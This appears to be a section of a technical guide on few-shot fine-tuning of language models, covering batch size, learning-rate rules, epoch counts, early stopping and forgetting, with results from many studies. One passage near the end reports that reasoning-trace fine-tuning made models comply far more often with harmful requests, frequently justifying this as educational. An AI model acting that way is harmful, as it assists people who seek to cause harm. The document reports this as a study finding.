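Halving the batch size has two effects. At a fixed number of epochs, the run takes twice as many update steps, and each step follows a noisier gradient because it averages over fewer examples. For a batch of $B$ examples drawn from a training set of $N$, the typical error in one weight's gradient is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{B}\cdot\frac{N-B}{N-1}}$$

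where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that weight's gradient across the $N$ individual examples. When $B = N$ the error is zero. Sixteen examples at batch size 16 give the full gradient at every step, and shuffling them changes nothing. At batch size 4, each epoch has four steps, each with an error of $0.45\sigma$. The table shows how the two effects combine for 16 examples. Its ceiling is the learning rate times the number of steps, as in the previous section.

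| Batch size | Epochs | Learning rate | Steps | Ceiling | Error per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 40 | $10^{-5}$ | 40 | 0.0004 | 0 |
| 4 | 40 | $10^{-5}$ | 160 | 0.0016 | $0.45\sigma$ |
| 4 | 10 | $10^{-5}$ | 40 | 0.0004 | $0.45\sigma$ |
| 4 | 40 | $2.5 \times 10^{-6}$ | 160 | 0.0004 | $0.45\sigma$ |

The first two rows differ in both gradient noise and how far the weights can move. The first and third rows differ in gradient noise but not in how far the weights can move, though the model sees each example 10 times in one and 40 times in the other.

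Small batches can also be unbalanced. If eight of the 16 examples are labelled "Yes" and eight "No", about one in 13 batches of four examples will contain only one label. Over 160 steps, about 12 such batches would push the model towards one answer regardless of the input, and later batches would have to undo that effect.

The full gradient is exact only for those 16 examples. An accidental pattern that fits all of them affects every full-batch step, so a larger batch does not remove it.

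### Scaling the learning rate with the batch

Two common rules say how to change the learning rate when the batch size is multiplied by $k$:

$$\eta \to k\,\eta \quad \text{(linear)} \qquad\qquad \eta \to \sqrt{k}\,\eta \quad \text{(square root)}$$

The linear rule comes from plain gradient descent. If the weights barely move over $k$ small-batch steps, the $k$ gradients add up to nearly the same update as one step on a batch $k$ times as large, at $k$ times the learning rate. In *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD* (2017), the rule held on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, up to a batch size of about 8,000.

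The square-root rule suits Adam-type optimisers when gradient noise dominates. AdamW divides the gradient by its usual size, which is then mostly noise. Quadrupling the batch halves the noise, which doubles the useful part of each step, but the run has only a quarter as many steps. Doubling the learning rate makes up the difference.

If the batch size goes from 4 to 16 on 16 examples, the linear rule would raise a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ to $4 \times 10^{-5}$, and the square-root rule would raise it to $2 \times 10^{-5}$. Neither argument applies well here. A batch of 16 contains every example, so the sampling noise vanishes instead of halving. A model can also go from wrong to right on all 16 examples within a few dozen steps, so successive gradients may differ a lot. AdamW's running averages don't have time to settle either. With the common setting $\beta_2 = 0.999$, the average of squared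 gradients takes 693 steps to halve the weight of an old gradient, far longer than a 40-step run. Large gradients from the start therefore still reduce the size of the updates at the end.

Even in longer runs, the best rate rises more slowly with batch size than either rule predicts. In *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) pretrained a 30-million-parameter model at batch sizes from 1 to 4,096. The square-root rule predicts that the best rate at batch size 1,024 would be 32 times the best rate at batch size 1, but it was about 3 times. O'Neill and colleagues fine-tuned on 5,000 examples and raised the batch size from 8 to 64, for which the two rules predict rates 2.8 and 8 times as high. The best rate was about 1.6 times as high for their smaller Qwen3 models and did not rise for Llama.

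### Why small datasets get so many epochs

BERT's developers recommended about three epochs, and many later researchers adopted that number regardless of dataset size. Three epochs take tens of thousands of steps on MNLI, but 96 steps on 1,000 examples at batch size 32, and three steps on 16 examples in a single batch. At a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, three steps can move a weight by at most about $3 \times 10^{-5}$, or 0.15% of a typical starting value in BERT.

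Researchers discovered the harm of training too briefly while trying to explain why BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, was so erratic on small datasets. In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) ran the same recipe 2,100 times on four datasets, with three epochs, a batch size of 16 and a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$. They varied only the random seeds for the new output layer's starting weights and for the order of the training examples. The standard deviation of accuracy was 6.9 points on RTE, which has 2,500 training examples, and 0.28 points on SST, a sentiment dataset with 67,000.

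The seeds for the starting weights and the data order mattered about equally. Fixing the starting weights reduced the spread on RTE only to 6.6 points, and fixing the data order reduced it to 6.7. Part of the spread came from failed runs, which scored no better than always giving the most common label.

Neither source of randomness exists in pattern-based fine-tuning with 16 examples in one batch, because the method adds no new layer and a single batch has no order. Differences between such runs must come mostly from which 16 examples the researchers drew, and less from dropout (randomly switching off activations during training), if they used it.

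Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning*, traced many of the failures to a missing line in the optimiser. Adam's running averages start at zero and are too small at first, so the standard algorithm corrects them. BERT's version left the correction out. For a steady gradient, step $t$ is then too large by a factor of

$$\frac{1-\beta_1^t}{\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}}$$

With $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$, the factor is 3.2 at step 1, 6.5 at step 10, 5.0 at step 40 and 1.3 at step 1,000. The error therefore matters only early in a long run on MNLI, but throughout a short run. Without the correction, 48% of Zhang and colleagues' runs on RTE scored below 55%, which is close to guessing. Adding the correction greatly reduced the spread in scores on all four datasets they tested.

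They also found that three epochs were often too few. On 1,000-example subsets, they compared the usual three epochs (96 steps) with longer runs of 200 to 3,200 steps, choosing the length by validation score. Mean accuracy on MNLI rose from 52.2% to 67.5%, and the standard deviation between seeds fell from 4.2 to 1.1 points. Scores rose less on other datasets, for example from 74.0 to 77.4 on QQP and from 89.7 to 90.9 on SST.

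Zhang and colleagues also improved MNLI accuracy without training longer, reaching 66.4% in the same 96 steps by replacing the weights of BERT's top few layers with random ones. The pretrained top layers seem to have been a poor starting point for the task, and extra steps partly made up for that.

In *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020) tested whether small datasets or short runs cause the instability. They trained on 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, either for three epochs or for as many steps as three epochs on the full dataset would take. Many of the three-epoch runs failed, but with the longer training one run failed on CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical, and none failed on the other two datasets. For QNLI, an inference dataset built from questions and answers, the longer run comes to about 312 epochs on the same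 1,000 examples.

They recommended a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$ with Adam's bias correction restored, warm-up over the first 10% of steps, a linear decay to zero, and 20 epochs. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over 25 seeds for this recipe and the original three-epoch one, both on full datasets. MRPC is a paraphrase dataset scored by F1. The CoLA score is a correlation multiplied by 100, so guessing scores 0.

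| Dataset | Original recipe | Recommended recipe |
|---|---|---|
| RTE | 50.9 ± 4.5 | 67.3 ± 2.7 |
| MRPC | 84.0 ± 3.9 | 90.3 ± 0.8 |
| CoLA | 45.6 ± 25.6 | 62.1 ± 1.8 |

The recipe changes both the optimiser and the run length, so the table can't show how much each contributed. The recipe's low learning rate also matters, since Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow found that training longer at a lower learning rate was an alternative to restoring the optimiser's bias correction.

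In three failed runs on RTE, BERT also became much worse at predicting masked words in Wikipedia text, while its training loss stayed at the level of guessing. It lost far less of this ability in successful runs. In the failed runs, gradients nearly vanished in the lower layers but stayed large at the top, so the top layers kept changing without learning the task. Resetting the top 10 or so of the 24 layers to their pretrained weights often restored the model's ability to predict masked words.

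*Adaptive Fine-Tuning of Transformer-Based Language Models for Named Entity Recognition* (Stollenwerk, 2022) shows that short training can hurt performance on a dataset of few-shot size. The task is to mark the names of people, places and organisations. The training data was half a percent of the CoNLL-2003 dataset, about 70 sentences, which gives five steps per epoch at batch size 16. After five epochs, the model found no names correctly in any of five runs. After 20 epochs, the mean F1 was 0.33. A version that kept training until validation loss stopped improving ran for about 49 epochs and reached 0.61. It also held the learning rate constant for longer, which may account for some of the gain. On the full dataset, all three methods scored about 0.92.

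All of these studies measured in-domain performance, so they don't show that more steps help out-of-domain. But they do show that cutting epochs to protect out-of-domain accuracy risks undertraining the model. A pattern-based model that has barely trained will keep its original HANS score because its weights have barely changed, and you can tell only from its in-domain score that it hasn't learned the task.

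### Small batches or large ones?

Recent advice on batch size conflicts. Marek and colleagues recommend the smallest batch that still keeps the hardware busy. *Unveiling the Secret Recipe* (Pareja, Nayak and colleagues, 2024) recommends batches of about 4,000 or 8,000 examples with a low learning rate.

Marek and colleagues argue that small batches earned a bad name because researchers left $\beta_2$ unchanged. At batch size 1, a fixed $\beta_2$ averages squared gradients over too few examples. They propose keeping the averaging period fixed in terms of data, which means changing $\beta_2$ to

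$$\beta_2^{*} = \beta_2^{\,B^{*}/B}$$

when the batch size goes from $B$ to $B^{*}$. A value of 0.95 at batch size 16 becomes 0.997 at batch size 1. When they repeated an earlier pretraining experiment with this rule, batches of 16 and 32 no longer did worse than batches of 128 and 256. In pretraining, small batches also tolerated a wider range of learning rates.

Their one fine-tuning test trained Gemma 3 4B for five epochs on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. They tried eight learning rates for each method and found that Adam still worked at batch size 1. They scored the models only on MATH, so the test didn't measure retention. They expect small batches to do best far from convergence, when the gradient is large compared with its noise. Forty epochs on 16 examples can drive the training loss close to zero, and they say a larger batch may be better in that situation.

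Pareja and colleagues trained Granite 7B, an IBM model, on 825,487 instruction examples at a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$. They scored it on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, where the original model scored 48%. They say that they ran each batch size for about the same number of steps. However, the number of examples they report at each run's best MMLU score implies very different step counts:

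| Batch size | Best MMLU | Steps to reach it | Epochs | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 51.6 | 16,401 | 2.5 | 0.33 |
| 3,840 | 52.6 | 962 | 4.5 | 0.019 |
| 7,680 | 52.9 | 1,157 | 10.8 | 0.023 |

The small-batch run took at least 14 times as many steps at the same learning rate, so its weights could move much further from their pretrained values. The large-batch runs also processed more examples. Pareja and colleagues suggest that less gradient noise keeps the model closer to its pretrained weights and so reduces forgetting, but they did not measure how far the weights moved. The differences in MMLU are about one point and come from a single seed. The gap was clearer on MT-Bench, a test of conversation scored out of 10, with 6.41 at batch size 128 and 6.83 at 7,680.

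Most of the scores rose above the original model's, so they mainly measure how much the models gained. ARC, a set of science questions, comes closer to measuring retention. After Llama 3.2 3B was trained on mathematics, reasoning and code, its ARC score fell from 78% to 75% with batches of about 4,000 and to 68% with batches of 128. The two recipes also used different schedules, and with Granite 7B their final scores differed by only one point.

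The number of steps explains much of the disagreement. Smaller batches help on the new task because they allow more steps per epoch. O'Neill and colleagues found that they lowered validation loss for this reason, and Joshi and colleagues saw similar gains at low learning rates without worse retention. But if the learning rate is too high for that many steps, the extra movement of the weights can do harm. Pareja and colleagues didn't try batch size 128 on Granite at a learning rate about 15 times lower, which would have roughly equalised the ceilings. They did try that batch size on Mistral 7B at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, and the larger batch still did better on MT-Bench, but the number of steps again differed.

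*Octen-WebGR* (2026) gives more direct evidence that steps matter more than batch size. Its models memorise which web pages answer which queries, and the experiment measured how much of an early gain survived further training. The 600-million-parameter model was trained with half to four times the usual batch size. When the learning rate summed over steps was the same, 67% to 72% of the gain survived at every batch size. That sum is the ceiling used here, but its values in the experiment, from 0.035 to 0.21, are far above those of a few-shot run. The experiment also measured forgetting of recently learned facts rather than of abilities from pretraining.

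A reinforcement-learning experiment in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) gives similar but less clear evidence. It trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, with 48, 32 or 16 questions per batch. The score measures how often the model is wrong when it answers its most confident questions first, so lower is better. As the batch size fell, the in-domain score stayed at 0.44 or 0.45, but the score on mathematics worsened from 0.30 to 0.49 and then 0.50. Scores on four other out-of-domain tests hardly changed. The paper suggests that the extra steps caused forgetting, but nearly all of the worsening on mathematics came between batch sizes of 48 and 32, when the number of steps rose by only half. Doubling the steps after that made almost no difference.

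The noise from small batches may still have an effect of its own. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) trained a network with one hidden layer to learn a sine curve from 40 points, and found that small batches caused larger swings and more forgetting. The benefit of larger batches levelled off at a batch size of 10, a quarter of the dataset. The dataset is close to few-shot size, but the network is very different from a pretrained language model. None of these studies ran the corresponding test on a language model, which would train on the same few dozen examples with small and full batches, at the same learning rate and for the same number of steps, and compare out-of-domain accuracy.

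## When do extra epochs hurt, and when do they help?

Extra epochs can change validation loss, the score on the trained task, the score on harder or different tasks, and retention, and these often move in different directions. Two studies from 2026 appear to give opposite advice, but they mostly measured different things. O'Neill and colleagues recommend about two epochs on 5,000 examples, because further passes tend to make a model worse at following other instructions. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues, 2026) reports a much better model from 32 epochs on 1,600 examples than from one epoch on 51,200.

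Validation loss can rise while accuracy improves, because the loss depends on the model's confidence as well as on whether its predictions are right. Suppose a model assigns one of two labels to each of ten held-out items. After two epochs, it gives the right label a probability of 0.8 on eight items and 0.3 on the other two, so its accuracy is 80% and its average loss is 0.42. After eight epochs, it gives the right label a probability of 0.99 on nine items and 0.001 on the tenth. Accuracy is now 90%, but the average loss is 0.70, almost all of it from the tenth item.

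This complicates early stopping, which means ending a run once a held-out score stops improving, or going back to the checkpoint where that score was best. In this example, early stopping on validation loss would pick the less accurate model. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 prompts and responses for 15 epochs, or 480 steps. Perplexity, which rises and falls with validation loss, did not track answer quality, so the researchers used 50 held-out prompts to choose checkpoints by hand from between the fifth and tenth epochs. People rated the final model's answers as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons.

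Zhou and colleagues also graded answers to 20 prompts of kinds missing from the training set. They judged 45% excellent and 20% failures, compared with 50% and 12% in their main sample of 50 prompts. Several passes over a small dataset did not obviously ruin the model's answers to unfamiliar requests, but 20 prompts are too few to reveal a modest loss.

The table shows how the four measures changed with extra epochs in more recent work. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) trained a model on facts, and *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained several on worked mathematics problems. A dash marks a measure with no comparable result.

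| Study | Training set | Epochs | Validation loss | Trained task | Harder or different tasks | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Neill and colleagues | 5,000 business examples | 1 to 8 | worse after about 2 | steady or better | – | worse in about half of cases |
| Kopiczko and colleagues | 200 to 51,200 reasoning traces | 1 to 256 | worse | – | better, then level or worse | worse, but less so than with fresh data |
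| Gekhman and colleagues | about 6,000 facts | up to 50 | – | worse after 5 to 10 | worse on new kinds of question | worse on known facts |
| Ren, Wang and colleagues | 20,480 reasoning traces | 1 to 16 | – | better, unless the rate is too high | worse, then better | worse at refusing harmful requests |

### Task scores hold while other abilities fall

O'Neill and colleagues at Baseten, a company that hosts AI models, trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on four tasks from its customers, including support and leasing. They used 5,000 examples of each task and trained for 1, 2, 4 or 8 epochs, with both LoRA and full fine-tuning. Each number of epochs was a separate run with its own complete learning-rate warm-up and decay. In every combination, validation loss reached its minimum within about two epochs and then rose steadily. On the harder tasks, it ended 40% to 120% above its minimum.

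A language model graded answers on the trained tasks, and its scores held steady or rose up to eight epochs. Meanwhile, scores on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions such as a word limit, fell in about half of the combinations. In the worst case that O'Neill and colleagues describe, full fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B on the support task, the IFEval score fell from 0.73 after two epochs to 0.34 after eight. IFEval scores fell by similar amounts with LoRA and full fine-tuning.

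O'Neill and colleagues attribute most of the loss to fine-tuning itself, because the untuned 8-billion-parameter models scored 0.78 and even two epochs lowered the score considerably. This fits Joshi and colleagues' remark that forgetting begins early in training. But the support example doesn't fit this pattern. If Qwen3-8B started near 0.78, it lost about 5 points in the first two epochs and 39 in the next six.

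The steady task scores call for some caution because the evaluator that judged the fine-tuned models also shaped their training data. To create each example, a model drafted an answer, the evaluator graded it and explained its faults, and the model revised the answer until it passed. A high score therefore shows that a model meets the evaluator's criteria, which it could do even if it had learned them too narrowly. Training on one task lowered the average score on each of the other three by 0.05 to 0.44 compared with the untuned models, which suggests some narrowing.

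In a follow-up with LoRA on three of the tasks, O'Neill and colleagues trained on 10,000 and 15,000 examples for 1, 2 or 4 epochs. Even with this additional data, four epochs always gave a higher validation loss than the best shorter run. When the total number of examples processed was the same (for instance, one pass over 10,000 instead of two over 5,000), the larger dataset lowered validation loss in all 12 comparisons, by 16% on average.

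The benefit of fresh data depended more on the task than on the model. Going from 5,000 to 15,000 examples in a single epoch cut the loss by about 20% on leasing and 8% on security, with little difference between models of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. IFEval scores were lower after four epochs than after one in ten of the 12 larger-data cases, by 0.15 on average. Each score comes from only 50 prompts and could easily be off by several points, but the direction is consistent.

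### Learning to finish an answer

Kopiczko and colleagues trained on reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that a model writes before its final answer. The traces were up to 10,000 tokens long and covered mathematics, code, instructions and general conversation. With a batch size of 1, the number of steps equalled the number of examples times the number of epochs, so they could keep the steps at 51,200 while training on fewer examples for more epochs. The table gives average accuracy on two years of AIME, a mathematics competition, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

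| Epochs | Examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2 | 15.0 | 8.4 |
| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6 | 25.4 | 21.8 |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5 | 33.4 | 29.1 |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5 | 37.6 | 25.7 |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8 | 36.2 | 22.9 |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4 | 30.4 | 12.4 |

With more epochs, Olmo3-7B's score more than doubled and then levelled off. The comparison was fair to the one-epoch runs, because Kopiczko and colleagues had chosen each model's learning rate by how well it worked for one epoch on 51,200 examples. The gains stopped around when a model could predict nearly every token of its training traces, and Kopiczko and colleagues suggest using this as a signal to stop training.

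Qwen3-4B reached that point soonest. By epoch 8, it predicted 96% of the training tokens correctly, and its accuracy then fell from 29.1% to 12.4% by epoch 128. It was the smallest of the three models and had a higher learning rate, $3 \times 10^{-5}$ instead of $2 \times 10^{-5}$. The lower rows of the table also use fewer examples, so the drop could come from less varied data as well as from repetition.

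Much of the improvement came from learning to stop. The models could write up to 30,000 tokens per question, and a model that was still reasoning at the limit scored nothing. One-epoch models finished only 24% of their outputs, and 32-epoch models finished 89%. A closer count for Olmo3-7B on GPQA separates finishing an answer from getting it right:

| Epochs | Finished | Correct, of all outputs | Correct, of finished outputs |
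|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.8% | 13.3% | 43.0% |
| 4 | 61.6% | 28.2% | 45.7% |
| 16 | 98.6% | 40.0% | 40.6% |

Among finished answers, accuracy hardly changed. This doesn't prove that the model's reasoning stayed the same, because the questions it finished after one epoch may have been the easier ones. If the one-epoch model had guessed at random among GPQA's four options whenever it failed to finish, it would have scored about 31%. So finishing alone, with no better reasoning on those questions, could account for roughly 17 points of the 27-point gain from one epoch to 16.

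Kopiczko and colleagues agree with O'Neill and colleagues that repeated examples lead to worse validation loss than fresh ones. They disagree about whether this matters, because in the reasoning runs accuracy improved with repetition even as validation loss rose.

Kopiczko and colleagues also used the MMLU knowledge test to check Olmo3-7B for forgetting. Training for many epochs on 200 examples lowered the score less than training for the same number of steps in one epoch on a larger dataset. However, MMLU only compares the probabilities of the answer options and doesn't require the model to generate text, so a model could keep its score and still lose the instruction-following ability that O'Neill and colleagues measured.

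### New facts come late and displace old ones

The clearest case for early stopping comes from training on facts that a model can't already supply. Gekhman and colleagues trained PaLM 2-S, a Google model, on short questions about places, people and organisations. Before training, they sorted the facts by collecting 170 answers to each question from the model, using ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt. They called a fact "unknown" if none of the answers was right, and "highly known" if the model's most likely answer was right with every prompt. Facts in between were "maybe known" if the most likely answer was right with only some prompts, and "weakly known" if only randomly sampled answers were ever right.

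They then trained on sets of equal size, each drawn from a single category, and tested on other questions. The table compares results from the epoch that scored best on held-out questions, usually between epochs 5 and 10, and from epoch 50, when the model had fitted every training example.

| Training facts | All test facts, early stop | All test facts, epoch 50 | Highly known facts, early stop | Highly known facts, epoch 50 |
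|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| Maybe known | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| Weakly known | 39.2 | 35.4 | 95.0 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |

Forty or more extra epochs did almost no harm when the training facts were highly known or maybe known. Accuracy on the highly known test facts dropped by about 21 points when the training facts were weakly known, and by about 40 when they were unknown.

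The harm came late because the model fitted unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. In mixed training sets, it had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones by the early stopping point. Removing the unknown examples made almost no difference there, but it helped a lot at epoch 50. Gekhman and colleagues summarised the pattern with a linear fit:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{N} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{N}$$

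$N$ is the size of the training set, and $N_{\text{known}}$ and $N_{\text{unknown}}$ are the numbers of known and unknown examples that the model has fitted so far. If half the training set is unknown facts, fitting all of them should lower accuracy by about 4.2 percentage points. Measured accuracy fell by the same amount between early stopping and epoch 50, from 43.0% to 38.8%.

Out-of-domain accuracy followed the same pattern. On seven kinds of question that never appeared in training, the two coefficients were 3.2 and −3.0, so learning unknown facts about where places are could make the model worse at naming who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues think the model learns a general habit of giving answers that its knowledge doesn't support. In an experiment that fits this idea, they replaced the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know", and accuracy on the questions that the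 model answered was 61.8% at both stopping points. These results all come from one model, because sorting the facts took more than 15 million model outputs.

An example that a model still gets wrong is not always a reason to keep training. In *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) turned the examples in ten fine-tuning datasets into multiple-choice questions and found that models still failed on 15.3% of them after training had converged. One cause was too little training on rare patterns, which more epochs might fix. Other causes were missing background knowledge and contradictory examples. In those cases, extra epochs may improve the training score only through rote learning.

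### Scores can fall before they rise

Comparing two numbers of epochs can also mislead, because scores don't always move in one direction. Ren, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 mathematics problems with reasoning traces, at a batch size of 256. After one epoch, or 80 steps, mathematics scores had improved a lot, but some science and coding scores had barely moved and instruction-following had got worse. If they had stopped there, they would have concluded that the training did not generalise.

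Over eight epochs, several of these scores fell at first, then rose above where they started. Coding went from 37.5% before training to 55.1%, GPQA from 44.1% to 63.3%, and IFEval from 64.2% to 68.9%. The model's answers grew very long during the dip and shortened as the scores recovered. Ren, Wang and colleagues think that the model first copies the length of the traces and only later learns the method in them. Recovery also needed good data. When the model was trained on short solutions of mixed quality to the same problems, coding ended at 20.4%, well below its score before training.

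Other experiments found the reverse. In *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025), scores on data unlike the training set peaked early (in one case, a fifth of the way through the run) and then declined. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) describes the same decline while loss on in-domain test data was still falling. Early stopping on validation loss would have ended those runs too late, although it would have ended the runs of Kopiczko and colleagues too early. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, suggests that the choice of test tasks may explain the opposite results, but no experiment has checked this by running both sets of tests on the same models.

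### Why the results differ

A model that answers with one label word has no long answer to finish, so it cannot gain what Olmo3-7B gained from repetition. It also has far less to learn from each example, since 16 labels amount to 16 target tokens, while a single reasoning trace can hold thousands. The reasoning results are therefore a poor guide to few-shot classification. But the form of the answer can't fully explain the effect of repetition, because one of the tasks used by O'Neill and colleagues had answers averaging about 3,000 tokens, and its validation loss still began to rise after about two epochs. Repetition doesn't always hurt models trained on labels, either. Bandel and colleagues found that six epochs on all of MNLI gave better HANS scores than one, though Duan and colleagues reported the opposite for 20 examples, without giving the scores.

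On short programming tasks, validation loss and the share of problems solved can even be best after the same number of epochs. In *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026), validation loss on HumanEval+, a set of 164 problems, was lowest after two epochs, at 0.389, compared with 0.409 after one and 0.444 after three. The share of problems that the model solved at least once in 100 attempts was also highest after two epochs, at 96.3%, compared with 95.7% after one and 95.5% after three. These differences in the share solved amount to about one problem.

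Extra epochs may hurt when they teach a model new facts and help when they draw on its existing abilities. This explanation fits more of the evidence. Repetition did little harm to PaLM 2-S when the training facts were "highly known" or "maybe known", and a lot when they were new. In the reasoning experiments, the gains don't seem to depend on the content of the answers. Kopiczko and colleagues trained Olmo3-7B for 16 epochs on traces that ended in wrong answers, and it scored 29.3% on GPQA, compared with 23.4% when the traces ended in right answers. Ren, Wang and colleagues raised Qwen3-14B-Base from 14.7% to 41.7% on AIME by training it on traces from a simple arithmetic game. In both cases, the models probably learned to use abilities they already had.

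Learning the contents of documents is closer to the case Gekhman and colleagues studied. In *MeMo* (2026), which trains models to serve as a memory for a collection of texts, accuracy mostly peaked at epoch 2 and then stayed level or fell slightly. *MeMo* attributes this to overlapping training questions, which repeat the same material even within one epoch.

Few-shot training on inference pairs mostly draws on what a model can already do. But a mislabelled or ambiguous pair may act like an unknown fact, because the model can fit it only by memorising it or adopting a wrong rule. If the model also fits such pairs last, early stopping would help for the same reason it helps with unknown facts. Nobody has tested this on a set of 16 examples, where one bad label is 6% of the data.

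**The number of steps.** Extra epochs usually mean extra steps, but steps alone can't explain the benefits of repetition. Kopiczko and colleagues kept the number of steps equal, as did Ren, Wang and colleagues in a second experiment. With 640 steps at batch size 32, eight passes over 2,500 examples gave 61.7% on AIME and 59.9% on GPQA, while one pass over 20,000 examples gave 48.0% and 46.8%. More distinct examples still helped when steps and passes were both equal. Eight passes over all 20,000 examples, with batches eight times as large, gave 66.0% and 63.3%.

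The number of training steps does affect which epoch is best. In *Don't Repeat Yourself*, models that trained on half as many problems needed one more epoch to reach their lowest validation loss. For the same reason, "two epochs" doesn't carry over to few-shot training. At batch size 16, two epochs take 626 steps on 5,000 examples but only two steps on 16 examples.

A few-shot run also repeats its examples with much less other text in between. In *Train Smarter, Not Longer*, Zuo, Zeng and colleagues (2026) pretrained a model of 100 million parameters on mathematics text repeated many times and mixed with different amounts of ordinary web text. Accuracy peaked after about 30 epochs when there was little web text between repeats, and after about 175 when there was as much web text as mathematics. Zuo and colleagues suggest that repeating a text helps once the model has begun to forget it. A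 run with 16 examples in one batch shows the model every example at every step, so it has no time to forget them. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) offers another reason why small datasets might overfit quickly. It reports that ordinary fine-tuning often begins to overfit between the second and fourth epochs, and offers the hypothesis that averaging each update over more than a thousand long texts reduces the problem. A few-shot run has too few examples to do this.

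Some of the harm blamed on extra epochs comes from keeping the learning rate high. O'Neill and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the support task for eight epochs, once at a constant rate and once with the usual decaying schedule. Validation loss was almost the same (0.13 with the constant rate and 0.14 with decay), but the IFEval score was 0.15 with the constant rate and 0.39 with decay. They suggest that the model recovers much of its lost ability as the rate falls. It may instead lose less in the first place, because a constant rate doubles the limit on how far the weights can move. A four-epoch run at a constant rate would have the same limit as the eight-epoch run with decay, so it could help distinguish the two explanations. The comparison is based on a single pair of runs.

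Ren, Wang and colleagues tried four schedules on Qwen3-14B-Base. The table gives the same ceiling for each run, ignoring warm-up.

| Epochs | Peak learning rate | Schedule | Ceiling | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | $5 \times 10^{-5}$ | cosine decay | 0.016 | scores dip, then improve |
| 16 | $5 \times 10^{-5}$ | cosine decay | 0.032 | most scores stable or still improving |
| 16 | $5 \times 10^{-5}$ | constant | 0.064 | some scores on other tasks fall late in the run |
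| 16 | $10^{-4}$ | constant | 0.128 | most scores fall, including mathematics |

The second and third runs used the same data, peak learning rate and number of epochs, but only the one without decay got worse, so sixteen epochs were not harmful in themselves. The results follow the same order as the ceilings, although the constant-rate runs also took large steps at the very end, when the model already fit its training data.

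**Model size and starting point.** Smaller models seem to get worse sooner with extra epochs. Qwen3-4B declined after eight epochs in a setting where Olmo3-7B stayed level up to 128. O'Neill and colleagues found that validation loss climbed faster in Qwen3-1.7B than in the 8-billion-parameter models. Ren, Wang and colleagues trained four sizes of Qwen3 on the same traces, and the 14-billion-parameter model improved the most. The 1.7-billion-parameter model gained little or got worse on every test and kept writing overlong answers.

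The amount of pretraining matters as well as size. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026), models pretrained for at most about 1,000 steps could repeat their fine-tuning data 64 times before validation loss got worse. Models with so little pretraining may have more left to learn from each example.

How much instruction-following ability a model can lose also depends on how much it starts with. Ren, Wang and colleagues used models with no instruction training, and their Qwen3-8B scored 54.8% on IFEval before fine-tuning. The 8-billion-parameter models that O'Neill and colleagues used started at 78% under stricter scoring, which suggests that they had already had instruction training. Extra epochs can teach some instruction-following to a model that has little of it and reduce it in a model that has a lot. That may be why IFEval scores rose over eight epochs in the experiments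 of Ren, Wang and colleagues and fell in those of O'Neill and colleagues.

Ren, Wang and colleagues used models without instruction training, which still often refused harmful requests before fine-tuning. After training on mathematical reasoning traces, the models complied much more often, frequently after writing that the request might serve an educational purpose. Training on the same problems and solutions without the reasoning increased compliance much less.

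## Does distance from the original weights predict the damage?

A few-shot run barely moves a model's weights, which could suggest that the model keeps nearly everything it knew. *RAFT* (2026), which proposes a gentler form of fine-tuning, treats a smaller distance from the original weights as a sign of less forgetting. It reports that SmolLM3-3B ended at a relative distance of 0.0458 with the new method and 0.0524 with standard fine-tuning. The new method also scored better on general benchmarks, but a comparison of two methods can't show that the smaller distance was the reason.

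### Three ways to measure the change

The simplest measure is the length of the weight change, usually divided by the length of the original weight vector:

$$\frac{\lVert\theta-\theta^{0}\rVert_2}{\lVert\theta^{0}\rVert_2}, \qquad \lVert a\rVert_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i a_i^2}$$

This uses the $\ell_2$ norm. The $\ell_1$ norm adds up the sizes of the individual changes, and the $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest single change, which AdamW's ceiling limits.

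Researchers can also run the same inputs through both models and compare the activations. Rofin and colleagues did this using principal angles, which they found were larger at higher learning rates.

KL divergence compares the models' output probabilities. For an input $x$, with $\pi_0$ the original model and $\pi$ the fine-tuned one, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)=\sum_y \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\ln\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}$$

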